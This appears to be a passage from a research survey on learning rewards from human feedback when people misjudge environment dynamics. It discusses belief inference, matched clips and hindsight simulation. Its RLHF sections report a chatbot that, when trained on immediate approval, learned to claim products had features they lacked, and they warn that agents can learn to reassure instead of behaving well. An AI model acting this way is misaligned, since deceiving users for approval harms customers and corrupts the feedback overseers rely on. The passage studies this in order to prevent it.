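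Even then, a learner can distinguish a goal from a belief only if the two affect behaviour differently across situations. In the earlier example, each extra edge tile lowered a plan's value by less than the one before for someone who feared a 1 in 3 risk of falling, whereas a plain dislike of edges would lower it by the same amount for every tile. A learner built with an accurate model of how the person plans, and with the correct assumption that any dislike would be equal for all tiles, can use this pattern to recognise a fear of falling.

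Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of goals and beliefs can still fit the same ratings, and that which one the method infers depends partly on their choice of distributions. If people also plan badly, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead, the method may wrongly attribute the effects to their beliefs or goals.

In their user study, a robot fetched coffee and could carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a wheeled robot perform the same seven demonstrations. The researchers had decided that the humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants thought it was more likely to, rating the risk at 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

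The method inferred both differences in the right direction from the ratings. When it used the true dynamics, it inferred that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since only 12 people per group gave valid responses and the study measured their true preference with a single question. The robot's looks also changed what people wanted, not just what they believed, so the study did not isolate the effect of a false belief.

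*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon et al., 2020) extended joint inference to continuous movement and to agents that sense their surroundings imperfectly. The method trains one network to act well under every combination of goal, dynamics and sensory noise in a chosen family, then searches for the combination that best explains the observed actions. It recovered the settings of simulated agents in "catching fireflies", a task from neuroscience. The simulated agents all belonged to the chosen family, and the method may be less accurate for an animal or a person who does not.

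### When the expert's environment is different

An expert can have correct beliefs and still mislead the learner, if the expert works in a different environment. A driver might demonstrate in one car for a learner that will control another. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove that this lowers the learner's return by at most

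γRd / (1 − γ)²

The bound compares the learner with one whose expert shares its environment. R is the largest reward in absolute value, and d is the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities, summed over next states. If γ = 0.9, rewards are at most 1, and slipping is one percentage point more likely in one environment than in the other, then d is 0.02 and the bound is 1.8, compared with a maximum possible return of 10.

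One robust method trains the agent to match the expert's pattern of visits to states under the worst-case dynamics within a set distance of the agent's own. It needs access only to the agent's environment, and it performed more stably than the standard method in simulated tasks.

The guarantee does not directly apply to false beliefs, because it assumes that the recordings show the expert's plans being carried out under the expert's dynamics. Someone who wrongly thinks the treasure grid wraps around still acts under the real dynamics, so the recordings show the robot stuck at the left edge instead of at the treasure.

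### Teaching people how to judge

To keep false beliefs about the future out of the answers, a designer could ask people to judge by partial return, as the 2017 instructions more or less did. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can follow such a rule, using the delivery-van grid from the 2022 study. They tried to move some groups towards partial return and others towards regret, in three ways:

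- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, with about 40 people per group. This needs the true reward, so it only tests whether people are open to influence.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with 10 people per group.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making", with 9 people per group.

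The table gives the percentage of answers that the target rule predicted correctly.

| Change | Partial return, control | Partial return, after change | Regret, control | Regret, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| displaying the quantity | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| teaching | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| teaching, then judging in a new grid | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| new question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

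When people were not influenced, regret predicted their answers better than partial return did in all four experiments, so there was more room to move people towards partial return than towards regret. The effect of teaching people regret did not carry over to the new grid, perhaps because the work tired them. The statistical tests treat answers as independent, but in the smaller experiments each group's answers came from only 9 or 10 people, so the effects there are less certain than the p-values suggest.

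Following the rule more closely did not always produce a better reward. When the researchers fitted rewards by partial return, answers from people who had learned that rule led to worse driving than answers from the control group. The clips were random, and too few pairs showed one attempt finishing while the other continued, which left the arbitrary constant undetermined. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

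The study shows that people can change how they judge. Because all participants had learned the true dynamics beforehand, it does not show that someone with a false belief can set that belief aside.

### Clips that start and end in the same place

The designer can instead leave the person's beliefs as they are and show pairs of clips that end in the same state, so that the person's estimate of future reward in the bootstrapped return is the same for both clips and cancels. If the clips also start in the same state, it makes no difference whether the person cares how much the robot has improved its position.

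In the treasure grid, one clip might show the robot going straight from square 2 to square 4, for a partial return of −2, and another might show it going to square 1 first and then to square 4, for −4. A person prefers the direct route with probability 0.88 whether they believe in the wall or the wrap, and whether they judge by partial return, bootstrapped return or regret. Regret is an exception when a clip shows something the person did not expect, because the preference then depends on their belief. For example, if the robot pushes at the left edge and stays put, a person who believes in the wrap may still think that pushing was a good decision.

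Such pairs can prevent the learner from wrongly inferring a penalty for edges. Suppose the short and long routes across firm ground both reach the goal, with returns of 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one. Someone who fears ice but judges the recorded outcome will prefer the short route, so the comparison gives no evidence for a penalty.

These comparisons can't show how much a person wants to reach the goal if reaching it ends the attempt, because either both clips include it or neither does. For the same reason, they can't show how much the person wants to avoid a fall that ends the attempt. The designer needs other questions to learn these preferences.

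Matching the end states of clips is easy on a grid, but a robot with continuous movements hardly ever reaches exactly the same state twice. A program would have to steer the robot to a common end point or treat nearby states as equal. The main evidence for matching end states is Marklund and Van Roy's simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, in which learning was faster when the clips ended on the same square.

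### Showing consequences before asking

People may correct a false belief themselves if they see what the agent's actions lead to. How quickly they do so depends on how wrong they are. Someone who thinks each of two edge tiles carries a 1 in 3 risk should expect five safe crossings in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, so a handful of clips ought to change their mind. For someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent per tile, it takes 75 safe crossings in a row before the expected chance of such a run falls below 5 per cent. Yet a believed risk of about 2 per cent per tile was enough to reverse the choice between the two plans.

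Experience does not always help either. The players in Reddy and colleagues' experiment had practised for 9 to 18 attempts beforehand and still crashed frequently without assistance.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues show people the consequences of a choice before asking for a rating, so that raters don't have to predict them. In their example, a customer who rates a shopping chatbot right after the conversation is rating what they expect from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In *hindsight simulation*, a separate model simulates what the customer buys and how it turns out, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing this.

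One chatbot was trained on immediate judgements and another on judgements made after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people each used one of the chatbots to shop for a product that had to meet a given requirement. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
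| rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers much worse off. A language model supplied all the judgements used in training, so the study tested the finished chatbots on people but did not test collecting hindsight feedback from people. The customers were also mistaken about which features a product had, not about how an environment responds to actions.

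The equivalent for a robot would be to show the judge a simulated crossing before asking whether the plan was good. The simulator can also be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors are less harmful than the judge's, because the simulator never receives the chatbot's claims and so gives the chatbot no incentive to distort them.

### A cautious judge may never see the truth

Showing people real behaviour can correct a mistaken belief only if the behaviour takes place, and Shaheen and colleagues warn that a fearful person may keep preventing it. Corrections and interventions are especially prone to this problem because they let the person prevent the event that would change their mind.

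When people compare recordings, the program selects which ones they see, so it can include crossings they would have stopped. A simulator can produce these recordings without risk, if people trust the simulator. With a physical robot, someone has to allow the first crossing, and the designer should not assume that the cautious person is the one mistaken.

A learner that estimates the person's beliefs does not need a crossing. If it knows that the person only wants to reach the goal quickly and safely, their repeated interventions at the edge are evidence that they expect a fall. The learner can then take that fear into account on other tasks without first correcting it.

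### Informing people or steering them

Changing how people judge can become manipulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. But when they asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the average was 6.3 out of 7 for regret and only 4.2 for partial return. Partial return would best keep false beliefs out of the data, but people found it less convincing, so some of their answers may have reflected the lesson more than their own view.

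Giving people accurate information about the environment is easier to defend, but inaccurate information can change their feedback in the same way. In the experiment with Elfie and the cliff, people's feedback followed whichever description of the ground they had read. The danger is greatest if the agent controls the information and earns reward for approval, because it can learn to reassure people instead of behaving well. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

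A designer can reduce this risk by keeping explanations and simulated outcomes outside the agent's control and checking them against the true dynamics. Asking people afterwards whether they stand by their answers would help show whether the explanation informed or merely swayed them.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the designer must know | Extra data | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
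| Reddy and colleagues | true dynamics; goals of several training tasks | demonstrations of those tasks | Lunar Lander, 12 players |
| Gong and Zhang | true dynamics; features of the reward; how people turn expectations into ratings | none beyond the ratings | 49-square grid, simulated; coffee task, 24 people |
| Herman and colleagues | features of the reward; that beliefs match the true dynamics | none beyond the demonstrations | satellite-image grid, simulated |
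| Kwon and colleagues | a family of models that includes the person's | simulated practice across the whole family | continuous firefly task, simulated |
| Viano and colleagues | how far the two environments may differ | practice in the learner's environment | continuous control, simulated |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, teaching | the rule people should follow | a lesson for each judge | small grids, 10 people per group |
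| clips with matching ends | which states count as the same | enough clips to find or create matches | 5 × 5 grid, simulated |
| Liang and colleagues | a simulator of consequences | a simulated outcome for each judgement | shopping chatbot, 200 people |

Methods that estimate beliefs are hardest to apply to large tasks. For continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues used models of the believed dynamics with at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations. These methods are most practical when a designer can describe the likely misunderstanding in a few numbers, such as how slippery the ground is or how strongly an engine pushes.

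Matching clips and simulated outcomes don't require the designer to guess what people have misunderstood, so they are more attractive when people could have misunderstood many things. But both require control over what people see, and a false belief can still affect the answer if a person judges the decision instead of the outcome.
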